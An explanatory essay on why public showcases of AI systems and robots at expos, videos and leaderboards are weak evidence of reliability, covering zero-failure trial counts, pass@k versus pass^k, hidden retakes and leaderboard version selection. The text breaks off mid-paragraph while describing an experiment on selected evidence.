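# Public showcases of AI systems as evidence of reliability

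## What a showcase is and what it is taken to prove

Companies, governments and event organisers regularly show AI systems to the public at trade fairs, summits, product launches and Olympic Games. At the recent World Internet Conference expo in Wuzhen, China, which closed on 5 November 2026, robots made coffee, danced, patrolled the halls and staged mock fights. According to LiveNews.co.nz's *Beyond the exhibition floor* (2026), a newswire release, the exhibitors wanted to show how far their machines had progressed and how close they might be to daily use. One visitor, the American content creator Evan Kail, stopped at a robot designed for emergencies by the Chinese company Unitree and said robots like it could make a difference if people used them to save lives.

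Visitors to the stand in Wuzhen could see that a robot can make coffee. To check the claim that such robots are nearly ready for daily use, they would have had to see them make thousands of cups in ordinary cafés with nobody from the manufacturer nearby.

People who watch videos of robots often misjudge what the robots can do. Nakajima (2026), in *Robot Demonstration Videos Should Include Transparency Disclosures*, surveyed 9,341 adults in Brazil, China, France, India, South Korea and the United States. Each watched 12 videos and judged whether the robot could do its task only in limited lab conditions or also in the real world, and what range of tasks it could manage. Viewers who got no added explanation chose the correct setting from two options 46.1% of the time and the correct range of tasks from three options 27.9% of the time, both below chance. Answers overestimated the robot 43.5%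 of the time on setting and 35.0% of the time on range of tasks.

Other viewers saw the same videos with a text that disclosed any computer-generated footage or remote control. Overestimates fell by only 1.6 percentage points for the setting and 1.1 for the tasks, so concealment explains little of the error. All the videos came from the institute that employed Nakajima. They were also shown in a survey, and a live audience might judge differently.

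Presenters have little reason to correct such impressions. *Formuler des promesses technologiques à l'aide de démos* (Rosental, 2019) treats public demonstrations of technology as a way of making promises and examines how demonstrators persuade an audience to support them.

### Showcases and other kinds of trial

A showcase is the use of an AI system at a public event where the system's owner or the event's host gains if people see it work. A demonstration is a short showcase in which the presenter chooses the tasks and setting, as in the mock fights in Wuzhen. In an event deployment, the system does a real job at the event, such as carrying passengers or watching crowds. Camera software watched crowds at the Paris 2024 Olympics. In a contest, several systems attempt the same task in public under published rules, and the organisers record failures.

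People also learn about AI systems from benchmarks (fixed sets of test tasks with a scoring rule), pilots (limited trials in the place where a customer may later use the system) and routine service. Showcases and these other sources differ in who picks the task, who counts the failures, who may step in, and who gains from a success.

| | Picks the task | Counts failures | May step in | Gains from a success |
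|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Presenter | Often nobody | Presenter's staff, sometimes out of sight | Presenter |
| Event deployment | Host and supplier | Host or supplier, if anyone | Staff on site, often in extra numbers | Host and supplier |
| Contest | Organisers, in published rules | Judges | Whoever the rules allow | Winner and organisers |
| Benchmark | Benchmark's authors | Scoring program, on every task | Normally nobody | Developers with high scores |
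| Pilot | Customer and supplier | Customer, if the terms provide for it | Staff, on agreed terms | Supplier |
| Routine service | Users and circumstances | Operator, regulator, people who complain | Regular staff | Operator, for as long as the service works |

An event's name does not reliably show which row it belongs in. *TechDemo* (2023), a journal issue on technology demonstrations, classes the 2016 match between the Go program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol as a demonstration presented as a competition. *From the stage to the shop floor* (People's Daily Online, 2026) describes an exhibitor at the World Robot Conference in Beijing in August 2026 that covered a wall with more than 30 screens. Each screen showed a live feed of a robot at work in a different Chinese city, including one at an intersection in traffic-police uniform and another in a car dealership. The robots were in service,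 but the wall was still a demonstration, because a visitor who watches a feed for a minute does not learn how often that robot failed over the previous month.

### Capability and reliability

A system's capability is what it can do at least once under some conditions. Its reliability is the probability that it does its task correctly under stated conditions over a stated number of uses or length of time. The number of uses matters because a robot with an independent 1% chance of failing each task completes 100 tasks without a mistake only about 37% of the time.

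Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that a completed task conclusively establishes a lower bound on what a system can do. It is much less clear how far the ability carries over to another context. They write that if a system answers 60% of a standard set of cybersecurity questions correctly, one can expect about the same on further questions from that set, but real tasks do not come from the set.

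One test measured how well GPT-4 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, could find and exploit a type of software flaw. In one set-up, the model exploited 71% of the flaws at the first attempt and 100% when it could try several times. An audience shown only the final attempt on each flaw would have seen the model succeed every time, though a user limited to one attempt would have seen it fail on nearly three flaws in ten.

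Distrust of showcases is hardest to justify when the result is a mathematical proof. Suppose a company announces that its AI system has proved an open conjecture, and publishes the proof in a form that a proof checker can read. A proof checker is a program that verifies each step against the rules of logic. If the proof passes and the formal statement matches the conjecture, that one success establishes the theorem, no matter who chose the problem, how many attempts came before or what the company stood to gain. It also establishes the system's capability, provided that the system found the argument rather than a mathematician.

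The published proof doesn't show the system's success rate, because it would look the same whether the company had tried one problem or five hundred. Mathematicians can often accept this, since the checker rejects bad proofs before anyone relies on them. A system that succeeds once in fifty tries is still useful to them, though each proof takes about fifty runs. A robot holding a hot drink has no such check, so a failed attempt can cause harm before anyone catches it.

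Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, apply the same rule to AI agents, systems that act through software or machines. They write that one completed run can be valuable evidence that something is feasible but reveals little about rare failures. They consider a company's own preview or product record good evidence of a system's existence, its design and the results of the company's own tests. Such sources usually lack, among other things, "complete denominators", the full number of attempts behind the reported successes.

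### The train and the aircraft

The sociologist Harry Collins made a related distinction in a 1988 paper, "Public Experiments and Displays of Virtuosity". People run an experiment to find out something they don't know, and competent observers may disagree about the result. In a display of virtuosity, practised performers show an audience an effect they have already mastered. Audiences can be misled when they mistake a display for an experiment. Collins was writing about two crashes staged in 1984.

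Britain's Central Electricity Generating Board moved spent nuclear fuel by rail in heavy steel flasks, which made the public uneasy. In July 1984 the board crashed a diesel train into one of these flasks at 100 miles an hour on television. Amusing Planet's *The Nuclear Flask Train Crash Test* (2024) describes two viewing stands, a live commentary, and music and refreshment marquees. Staff had laid the flask's wagon on its side diagonally across the track, with its wheel assemblies detached, as if it had derailed. The collision wrecked the train, but the flask stayed intact and lost very little pressure, according to IFLScience.

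The engineers had good reason to expect that, because they had already put the flask through laboratory tests, as Hackaday's *Retrotechtacular* recounts. According to IFLScience, conventional tests could have provided most of the information gained from the crash. But the board's chairman, Sir Walter Marshall, presented the crash to the cameras as the decisive test. Collins and Pinch (2002), in *Crash!*, quote him as saying of anyone who still had doubts that "they're not going to be convinced by anything." He added that people need not worry at all about the transport of spent fuel. The crash had shown that one flask could survive one kind of collision, but Marshall's conclusion also covered fires, falls and badly fitted lids.

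On 1 December 1984, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and NASA deliberately crashed an obsolete Boeing 720 to test FM-9, a fuel additive meant to stop jet fuel from forming a mist that catches fire in a crash. According to NASA, the additive had already suppressed ignition in simulated impacts. The FAA called the event an "impact demonstration". A remote pilot brought the aircraft down onto a dry lakebed in California, where steel structures had been placed to tear it open. The aircraft did not hit the ground as planned, and a large fire followed.

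NASA's record of the test, *Full-Scale Transport controlled Impact Demonstration*, describes the crash as a setback for the fuel's researchers, but also as much more severe than planned, with ignition sources hotter than expected and airflow in which nobody had tested the fuel. The FAA's final summary, *Antimisting-fuel research and development for commercial aircraft*, still judged the goal achievable with more development and testing. Other parts of the trial went well. *Controlled Impact Demonstration Review* (1985) describes a survivable impact, working emergency exits and fire-blocking seat layers that gave significant protection.

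Collins and Pinch, in *The Golem at Large*, call this difficulty the experimenter's regress. Nobody can be sure that a test was done properly until they know what the right result is. The engineers asked at length whether the conditions had been fair after the aircraft burned, but the board had no reason to ask after the train crash, which went to plan. A successful display raises the same doubt about its conditions, but its owner has no motive to bring it up.

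Collins and Evans (2002), in *The Third Wave of Science Studies*, observe that people one step removed from a dispute become certain sooner than the specialists in the middle of it, because they learn of the work from sources that condense and simplify it. Just Tech's *Behind the Curtain*, a researcher's account of a year inside a robotics lab, gives a small example. A humanoid robot failed for months to take the cap off a bottle. One night it haltingly succeeded, and the success became one second of a video. Viewers of the video had no way to know about the months of failure, as everyone in the room did.

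### The five premises

Set out in full, the argument from a showcase to reliability needs five premises:

1. There were enough trials.
2. What people saw was not picked for success.
3. The AI did the work.
4. The system on show is the one that people will use.
5. Conditions at the event resemble ordinary ones.

If all five hold, the success rate at the event is a fair estimate of the success rate in ordinary use. Any of them could fail for a robot that makes coffee at an expo. A visitor who sees it fill three cups can't tell whether it fails once in ten cups or once in a thousand. If the exhibitor runs it only at the hours when it has been working well, the three cups are also a selected sample. An assistant behind the counter may straighten each cup, or a person in another room may be steering the arm. The café version may have a cheaper gripper and different software. A café also has wet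 floors, odd mugs and customers who change their minds, which the robot may not have to deal with at the expo.

If a showcase has too few trials to prove that a good system is reliable, more trials would fix that. They wouldn't help if a hidden operator was running the machine, because a thousand more cups would be evidence about the operator. The same problem arises if the showcase uses a special version of the machine or a stand unlike any café, since the count may be accurate but doesn't measure how the product performs in actual use.

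It is hard to settle whether two systems are "the same". Zhu and Cai treat the system under test as a combination of the AI model, the software around it, the environment, and the person or institution that gives it its task. A change in any of these can change the results. GPT-4 Turbo exploited 71% of software flaws at the first attempt in one test, but only 5% in an earlier test with different software around it.

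### The case for showcases

Showcases have value as evidence because they happen in public, before people who do not work for the owner, and can go wrong there. In the aircraft crash, for example, two government agencies invited attention to a fuel they believed in, and the result was a fire. An event deployment can be even more demanding, since the system has to work for days among strangers who have not rehearsed with it, which few laboratory tests require.

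A showcase also puts the owner's reputation at risk, and the owner usually knows more about the system's failures than the audience does. A company that expected its robot to fall over every ten minutes would be unwise to put it on stage for an hour. So, in addition to what the audience sees, the decision to hold a showcase is some evidence that the owner expects it to succeed.

This argument is only as strong as the risk the owner takes. A hidden operator makes a robot less likely to fail in public, and if it does well the audience credits the machine. Just Tech describes a speaker who asked a humanoid robot for a hug on stage and got one, to applause, while an operator with a headset controlled every movement out of sight. Nakajima also doubts that reputation keeps presenters honest. An impressive video brings investment and recruits immediately, whereas the penalty for ambiguous framing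 is uncertain, and roboticists have no agreed standard for what counts as misleading. Even an owner who takes the full risk, with no operator and no second take, is betting only that the system will get through the event, and can be quite sure of that without knowing how it would do in a year of ordinary work.

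## How many successes show that a system is reliable

Suppose a robot at a trade fair makes ten cups of coffee and spoils none of them. Suppose also that the ten cups were not selected from a larger number, that nobody helped the robot, and that a café will buy the same machine and use it in the same way. The only remaining question is whether ten cups are enough to show that the robot is reliable. A robot that spoils one cup in twenty would make ten good cups in a row about 60% of the time, and one that spoils one in ten would do so about 35% of the time. Visitors who saw ten good cups therefore could not tell either robot from one that almost never fails.

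### Runs without a failure

Let R be the robot's reliability on a single cup. If the cups are independent, so that the result of one does not change the odds for the next, the probability that n cups in a row succeed is R^n. The lower R is, the less likely a clean run becomes. By convention, statisticians reject any value of R that would produce the clean run less than 5% of the time. Setting R^n equal to 0.05 and solving for R gives the lowest reliability that is still compatible with the run at 95% confidence:

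R = 0.05^(1/n)

For ten cups, 0.05^(1/n) is about 0.74, so ten successes in a row support a claim of only 74% reliability. For longer runs, a shortcut called the rule of three gives nearly the same answer. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so 0.05^(1/n) is close to 1 − 3/n, and the highest failure rate compatible with n successes in a row is about 3/n.

| Successes in a row | Lowest compatible reliability | Highest compatible failure rate | Rule of three |
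|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 36.8% | 63.2% | too few trials |
| 10 | 74.1% | 25.9% | 30% |
| 20 | 86.1% | 13.9% | 15% |
| 50 | 94.2% | 5.8% | 6% |
| 299 | 99.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 99.9% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

To support a claim of 99% reliability, an exhibitor needs 299 cups without a failure. If one cup is spoiled, the requirement rises to 473. *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) notes that mechanical and electrical engineers have long used this method. Its simplest form assumes that every run has the same chance of failing. *Physical AI: Concepts, Techniques, and Challenges* (2026) applies the method to a laboratory robot that handles vials. Twenty clean runs are still consistent with a failure rate as high as about 14%, and a robot that completes a demonstration may still fail to produce usable samples over a working day.

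The bound is a lower limit, not a best guess. A robot that has made ten good cups may well be 99.9% reliable, but ten cups aren't enough to show it. To find the probability that the robot is more than 74% reliable, one has to start with a belief about its reliability before the first cup and update it with the results, and the "95% confidence" in the bound is not that probability.

Comparing two machines takes even more trials. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) estimates that telling a 60% success rate from a 70% one, with the usual error limits, takes about 356 independent trials of each robot. *RoboLab* (2026), a set of simulated robot tasks, uses ten trials per task and warns that a result near 50% is then uncertain by about 30 percentage points either way. It recommends at least 100 trials for any conclusion about a single task. A visitor who watches two robots fold five shirts each has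 almost no basis for preferring one.

### Rare failures

Showing that a system is reliable takes many more successes when the failure that matters is rare. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report from the American research organisation RAND, applied the same formula to self-driving cars. Road crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that its cars do no worse, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars running day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to drive that far.

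That calculation assumes the cars never kill anyone. If their death rate is instead close to that of human drivers, the company would have to record about 96 deaths to estimate the rate to within 20%. Kalra and Paddock calculate that this would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet. Injuries and crashes are far more common than deaths, so a few million miles without any could be enough to check those rates.

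Deployments at events are tiny on this scale. A hypothetical self-driving shuttle might cover 5,000 miles during an expo without a crash. In the figures that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers had 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles, so an average driver would have a 99% chance of covering the same distance without one. A shuttle that crashed 50 times as often would still have a 62% chance of finishing the event without a crash.

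### Long tasks

A task that an audience sees as one success is often a chain of steps. If any failed step ruins the task, a chain of 100 steps that each work 99% of the time succeeds only about 37% of the time (0.99^100). For the chain to succeed 99% of the time, each step must work about 99.99% of the time. Showing that takes about 30,000 steps without a failure, or roughly 300 full runs of the task, so a company can't reduce the testing it needs by counting steps instead of runs.

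These figures are too pessimistic for a system that detects and repairs its own mistakes. If it detects a failed step with probability d and a repair then works with probability r, the share of steps that stay failed drops from f to f × (1 − d × r). If f is 1% and both d and r are 90%, only 0.19% of steps stay failed, and the chain of 100 steps succeeds about 83% of the time instead of 37%.

But detection and repair can fail for the same reason as the original step. *Physical AI: Concepts, Techniques, and Challenges* names shared calibration errors, wear and contamination as causes. If a robot misses a cup because its camera is misaligned, that camera may also show the cup as full. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, February 2026) still listed recovery from basic errors in longer workflows among the things that leading general-purpose AI systems struggled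 with.

### One success in several tries, or success every time

When researchers run a system k times on the same task, they can measure how often at least one try succeeds (pass@k) or how often all k succeed (pass^k). If each try succeeds independently with probability p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k is p^k. A system that succeeds 90% of the time therefore has a pass@4 of 99.99% and a pass^4 of about 66%. A high pass@k is enough for a mathematician who can use a proof checker to find a correct attempt, but a café needs a high pass^k because it relies on the system succeeding every time.

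*LEAF* (2026), a test of AI models that control robots, shows how much retries can raise the number of successes. The test has 40 tasks in three versions each. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed 50.0% of the 120 versions at the first attempt and 86.7% within three attempts. In 34 of the tasks, however, the scene went back to its starting state before each retry, whereas in a café someone would have to clean up spilled coffee before the robot could try again.

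An average success rate may also not show what kind of failures a user will meet. Two coffee robots might each get 90% of orders right, but one makes nine of the ten drinks on the menu perfectly and always ruins the tenth, while the other ruins one order in ten at random. The café can prevent the first robot's failures by taking the tenth drink off the menu, but no change to the menu will prevent the second's. For this reason, Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) argue in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks* that a less capable system with systematic failures is easier to deploy than a more accurate one that fails unpredictably.

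*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that Google researchers built to measure consistency on easy questions. It has 544 questions, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four, each with an original and three close variants that change, for example, the names or the layout. The researchers asked each of 18 models every question six times, without tools. From the answers, they estimated how often a model given four tries at each question in a family would get all 16 right.

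The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, and each got at least one right answer in every family. But they got all 16 tries right in only 85.8% of families on average, with a range from 80.5% to 92.4%. The gaps between models were also wider on this stricter measure. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 trailed the leader, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, by 6.6 percentage points on single tries and by 29.4 points when every try had to succeed.

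Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model in an earlier panel had got wrong, so these failure rates don't apply to everyday questions. Human volunteers with pen and paper answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly, but each had one try and saw no variants, so it is unknown how consistent they would have been.

Agents have more chances to go wrong because they take many steps and use software tools. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on 165 general assistant tasks, which required web browsing and work with files, and 26 simulated customer-service tasks. Each agent attempted each task five times under the same conditions. The researchers then reworded the instructions, changed data formats and made some tools fail.

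The consistency score is 1 if an agent always succeeds or always fails at a task and 0 if it succeeds half the time. An agent that succeeds in four of five tries would score only 0.36. All the models scored low, and larger models were often no more consistent than small ones. Most agents coped well with broken tools and changed formats, but many succeeded less often when the request was merely reworded. Over the 24 months, overall reliability improved only slightly on the assistant tasks and moderately on customer service, while accuracy rose much faster.

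Rabanser and colleagues used a single software set-up for each group of tasks, and another might give different results. The newest OpenAI and Anthropic models they tested, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, are older than any of the five leaders on Humanity's First Exam. Those newer models may be more consistent as agents too, but a test of single questions can't show whether they are.

### Repeats on one stage

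The formula for a clean run is valid only for independent trials, and repeated trials on one stage are rarely independent. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) points out that a robot in ordinary use has to deal with changes in camera viewpoint, the wording of instructions, the starting positions of objects and the height of the table. On a stage, most of these stay the same. Stage lighting that happens to suit the robot's camera also helps it with all ten cups.

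Humanity's First Exam illustrates how little repeating a question can add to the evidence from the first try. GPT-6.2 Astra answered 97.8% of questions correctly on a single try. If its tries had been independent, it would have answered correctly four times out of four on about 91.5% of questions, but the actual figure was 97.5%. The model could nearly always repeat a correct answer, and it kept failing the few questions that it failed.

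The variants were much more informative. Among the 12 best models, failing one question in a family only weakly predicted failing the others, so a slightly changed question provided almost as much information as a new trial. An audience would therefore learn more from trials with four cups of different shapes than from trials with forty identical ones.

Statisticians account for dependence between trials by estimating how many independent trials would give the same information. If n trials come in sessions of m trials each, and results within a session have a correlation of ρ, they are equivalent to about n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ) independent trials. With a correlation of 0.5, 100 cups on one stand are equivalent to about two independent cups, while ten cups at each of ten cafés are equivalent to about 18. For this reason, *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026) recommends adding sessions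 rather than running more trials in each session.

Counting successes fairly takes a lot of work. *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (TRI LBM Team, 2025), a study by Toyota Research Institute, tested whether robots do better when their control model has first learned from hundreds of tasks instead of one. The team ran 1,800 trials on real two-armed robots, with 50 for each combination of task, model and test condition. The tasks ranged from placing a kiwi in the middle of a table to coring and slicing an apple.

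For each starting arrangement, an evaluator ran every model in random order without knowing which model was running. Between runs, the evaluator put the objects back by matching the camera view to a reference image. The team also ran trials with unfamiliar objects, clutter or a different robot station, and success rates fell on most tasks. Other staff rechecked about 27% of the recorded trials and disagreed with the original verdict on success in 2.3% of those they rechecked.

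Models that had learned from many tasks and then trained further on the task at hand did better overall. The team wanted to compare models, not to certify any robot as reliable, so it chose tasks hard enough for success rates near 50%. Fifty trials would have been too few to certify reliability, since even a perfect score is consistent with a failure rate as high as 5.8%. The team warns that many robotics papers use fewer trials and may be measuring statistical noise.

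It is often hard to tell how many trials a reported success rate is based on. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (Abuelsamen, 2026) surveyed 113 papers on robot hands and found that only 70 stated the number of trials. The survey may have missed some counts, so the true figure could be higher. Nearly all the papers defined success, but no two used the same definition.

### What engineers know beyond the count

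Engineers could fairly object that they never judge a machine only by how many times it has run without a failure. They also test its parts, study how it tends to break and run it in simulation. Kalra and Paddock accept this for simple equipment. Manufacturers can verify a curtain air bag without 275 million miles of driving. They can measure in the laboratory how fast it inflates and how it responds across a range of temperatures, then confirm the result in a few crash tests.

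Component tests are useful because a manufacturer can run a pump 2,995 times on a bench far more easily than it can stage 299 complete performances. If a machine has ten parts that all have to work, and each is 99.9% reliable, multiplying the ten reliabilities gives about 99% for the whole machine. This calculation holds only if the parts fail independently and assembling them causes no new failures.

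Engineers who know how a machine fails can also test it in fewer trials. If they know that a gripper drops only cups that are too heavy, they can test it with the heaviest cup on the menu and skip the lighter ones. They also learn more from each trial than an audience does, because they can see how close the machine came to failing. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) found that researchers needed fewer trials to tell which of two robot control programs was better if they scored partial progress instead of only success or failure.

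This reasoning holds only if failures follow a known pattern, and a learned model's failures may not. In one family of questions on Humanity's First Exam, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant but had little trouble with the other three. The Toyota team tested one of its models, of the type that did best overall, on turning a cup upside down in simulation. In 89 of 200 runs, the robot never left its starting position. When the team changed the lighting and the look of the scene, which should have made the task harder, the robot no longer froze. An engineer who had tested only the harder version would have had good reason to expect the easier one to work.

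Simulation can provide far more trials than physical testing can. The Toyota team ran more than 47,000 simulated trials alongside its 1,800 real ones. GlobalSpec's coverage of the RAND report lists simulators, accelerated testing, scenario tests and pilots among the methods that could supplement road tests. But simulated successes are evidence of reliability only to the extent that the simulator matches reality on the same task. In the Toyota study, real robots did better on two simple tasks than simulated ones. A time limit in the simulator seemed to explain one of the differences, and the team had not explained the other. Simulators can also err in the opposite direction and make a robot look more reliable than it is.

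Engineers can therefore rely on their knowledge instead of trials if they understand what makes the system fail, have tested it in the worst conditions it will meet, and have checked any simulation against real runs. The engineers who staged the 1984 aircraft crash met only part of this standard because they had not tested their fuel additive in the airflow that the crash produced.

A visitor at a trade fair cannot check any of these conditions by watching. The ten cups of coffee would look the same whether the exhibitor had run ten thousand bench tests and listed every known fault or had only got the robot working the night before. An exhibitor with good records could publish them, including the number of trials and sessions and every failure. Visitors would then have a reason to trust the robot, based almost entirely on the records.

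## Selection of what is shown and reported

An exhibitor that publishes no records still decides what visitors see. Ten good cups of coffee from a robot count as ten trials only if nobody selected them from a larger number of attempts. Most showcases involve some selection, which can happen at four points. The company chooses which machine to send and can leave behind one that spills. It also chooses the task, so a robot that makes good espresso but bad milk foam may serve only espresso. It chooses which attempts the public sees, most easily when it edits a video. Afterwards, journalists and social media users choose which moments to repeat, and the company has much less control over that.

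Such selection doesn't require dishonesty. An engineer who films until a take works may only want a usable video, and few people would visit a trade fair where exhibitors chose their machines at random. Selection still weakens the evidence, and for hidden attempts it is possible to calculate by how much.

### Hidden attempts

A presenter who may try k times and show one success benefits from pass@k, the chance that at least one of k tries succeeds. If each try succeeds independently with probability p, that chance is

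1 − (1 − p)^k

Unlike researchers who report pass@k, the presenter need not tell the audience what k is.

If a robot makes a good cup 30% of the time, its owner has a 30% chance of filming a good cup in one attempt and a 97% chance of filming at least one in ten attempts. For a robot that is 90% reliable, the chances are 90% and almost 100%. The likelihood ratio measures how much a video of one good cup helps a viewer tell which of the two robots made it. It is the probability of getting a good cup on film with the 90% robot divided by the probability with the 30% robot.

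| Attempts the presenter may make | Chance of a success to show, 90% robot | Chance of a success to show, 30% robot | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 30% | 3.00 |
| 2 | 99% | 51% | 1.94 |
| 3 | 99.9% | 65.7% | 1.52 |
| 5 | over 99.99% | 83.2% | 1.20 |
| 10 | over 99.99% | 97.2% | 1.03 |

A viewer who at first thinks a video is equally likely to show either robot should raise the chance that it shows the better one to 75% after seeing a success in a single attempt. If the success is the best of ten attempts, the chance rises only to about 51%. It takes about 38 such videos of the same robot to equal the evidence from one success in a single attempt.

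Viewers often have to guess how the company made the video. A viewer who thinks one take and ten takes are equally likely should use a likelihood ratio of about 1.5.

A long unbroken take is harder to fake by selection. A robot that makes a good cup 30% of the time has less than one chance in a billion of making 20 in a row, even if its owner films ten runs of 20 and shows the best. But selection still makes smaller differences in reliability harder to detect. In a single run, 20 good cups in a row are about 6.7 times as probable with a 99% robot as with a 90% robot. If the owner can show the best of ten runs, the ratio drops to about 1.4.

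The presenter could restore most of the lost information by stating the number of attempts. If viewers can trust a caption that reads "first take", the likelihood ratio is 3 again. A caption that reads "seventh take, after six failures" would be about 39,000 times as likely with the 30% robot as with the 90% robot.

### Live attempts

A presenter who announces a single attempt in advance and then makes it live has fixed k, the number of attempts, at one, and the audience will see the result whether it succeeds or fails. The announcement matters as much as the live audience. Without it, the presenter can drop the attempt from the programme if the system fails that morning, or perform at thirty fairs a year and publicise only the one where everything worked.

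Even so, the company has chosen the machine and the task. A robot might manage one trick 99% of the time and nine others only half the time. If the company announces the reliable trick, the robot will almost certainly succeed on stage, and the audience will learn nothing about the other nine.

The choice of task also affects what people imagine the robot can do. In Ars Technica's *The skeptic's guide to humanoid robots going viral on the Internet* (2026), Jonathan Hurst, a robotics researcher and cofounder of the robot maker Agility Robotics, says that a dancing robot arm may just look cool, but when a humanoid robot does the same dance, people assume it can do whatever a person who dances could do. He says that many start-ups exploit this assumption to raise money. Hurst competes with some of them, but his point holds even if the dance is live, unedited and flawless.

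### Choosing the best of 27 models

Companies rarely reveal how many versions of a system they tried before presenting one. For a while, outsiders could count these versions on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard for AI models. A visitor types a request, two unnamed models answer it, and the visitor votes for the better answer. A statistical model then turns the votes into a score for each AI model, adjusted for the strength of its opponents.

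*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some companies could enter several unreleased versions of a model at once, see the scores and publish only the best. The researchers counted 27 private versions from Meta between January and March 2025, shortly before it released its Llama 4 models, and ten from Google. They found none from academic labs. Meta had another 16 on a separate leaderboard for models that work with images.

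The researchers also tried the method themselves. They entered two copies of a small model, Aya-Vision-8B, without telling the organisers that they were identical. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models between them. They then entered two different versions of a larger model, both of which had looked like good candidates for release. These scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. On the scale usual for such ratings, a model with a 38-point lead wins about 55% of direct comparisons, so a small difference in quality can move a model many places.

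Arena, the organisation behind the leaderboard, replied that the scores of the identical copies were within each other's margins of error, so they weren't evidence of different performance. This is correct, but it doesn't answer the complaint, because a company that is allowed to publish the higher of two scores benefits even if the difference is due to chance. Arena also said that any company could submit as many private versions as capacity allowed, but Singh and colleagues' objection was that only some companies seemed to know this.

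The size of the gain is less certain. Singh and colleagues gave two inconsistent results from simulations. One passage reports a gain of about 100 points from testing ten versions, and another reports about 50 points from testing 20. An unsigned critique, *Feedback on Figure 7*, simulated 50 identical versions and found negligible differences between their scores. It argued that the larger figures came entirely from the researchers' assumption about how much versions vary.

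Both sides could be right about their own case, because when a company picks its best-scoring version, the gain comes partly from luck and partly from real differences between versions. If 27 identical versions each had a margin of error of 20 points either way, the best of them would score about 20 points too high on average. Four times as many votes would halve that margin. The critique's simulation left out the real differences between versions, and the gain from those is genuine if the company then releases the winning version.

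Arena's policy, as updated in April 2026, requires a company to confirm in writing that the model it tests before release is identical to the one it will release, and to make that model public within two weeks of the score. Readers cannot learn from these rules alone how many other versions the company tried.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* came mostly from researchers at Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard and therefore had an interest in the outcome. The paper discloses this. The count of private versions and the scores of the test entries are easier to trust than the simulations, because they depend on fewer assumptions.

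Luck has less effect when each score comes from many tasks. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) estimated how much selection inflates the top score on five versions of SWE-bench, a test in which AI models fix problems in real software. The correction was between 0.5 and 1.7 percentage points, depending on the version and the method. Selection has a much larger effect on a video of a robot making one cup of coffee. If the robot succeeds 30% of the time, a company that films ten attempts and shows only the best has a 97% chance of showing a success. But the paper also placed between 3 and 13 models in the top tier of each test, so luck could still determine which company can claim first place.

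*Certified Corruption Budgets* (2026), a mathematical paper on leaderboards, calculates that if a developer can choose the best of V versions, the strength of evidence readers should demand grows in proportion to V. In the paper's example, choosing among 27 versions helps a developer as much as forging 35 comparison results. If a developer registers its versions in advance, readers at least know what V is.

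### Why silence should count as bad news

Companies could end much of this uncertainty by publishing their failures, and economists have an argument that most companies should want to. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) models a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product. He may withhold any of them but may not lie, and the buyer knows that the salesman earns more when he sells more.

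Suppose four companies make coffee robots that get 90%, 70%, 50% and 30% of cups right. Customers know the four figures but not which company has which. If no company publishes its figure, customers assume the average, 60%, for each robot. The makers of the 90% and 70% robots would gain by publishing, so they do. Customers then assume 40% for the two silent companies, the average of the remaining figures. Now the maker of the 50% robot gains by publishing too. Only the maker of the 30% robot is left, and silence no longer helps it because customers can infer its figure.

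In Milgrom's model, the buyer assumes that anything the salesman withholds is unfavourable, so the salesman's best response is always to disclose everything.

Milgrom points out that the result depends on a strong condition, that the buyer can check both the data and the statement "I have reported everything I know". A company can prove that its robot made a good cup by letting people watch, but it can't so easily prove that there were no other cups. Milgrom suggested studying a buyer who doesn't know how much data the salesman has, but he left that for others. An audience at a showcase is usually in the same position as that buyer.

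He studied a buyer who has time for only part of the data. The salesman reports the most favourable pieces, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst one reported. If a short demonstration has room for three cups of coffee, then under this model all three will be good whenever the company has three good ones to show. A sensible customer will conclude only that the robot has made at least three good cups, and so isn't fooled but doesn't learn much.

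### What people do with missing results

Real audiences are less suspicious than Milgrom's buyer. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) describes a simple game in which a sender could disclose or withhold private information before a receiver acted. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Many receivers weren't sceptical enough about the withheld information unless they got repeated feedback.

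The senders seem to have understood this. How much they withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to act, and their expectations were accurate on average. A company that leaves failures out of its video may be making the same calculation, and this evidence suggests it would often be right.

*What You See Is All There Is* (Enke, 2020) measured how far people's estimates go wrong when they see only selected evidence. A computer drew six numbers, each 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 or 150, and participants in Bonn earned money for estimating the average. Each participant saw one of the numbers and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The computer then showed the remaining numbers that agreed with the guess and hid those that disagreed, unless it needed some of them to show at least three numbers. Participants knew this rule and had to answer questions about it correctly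 before starting.

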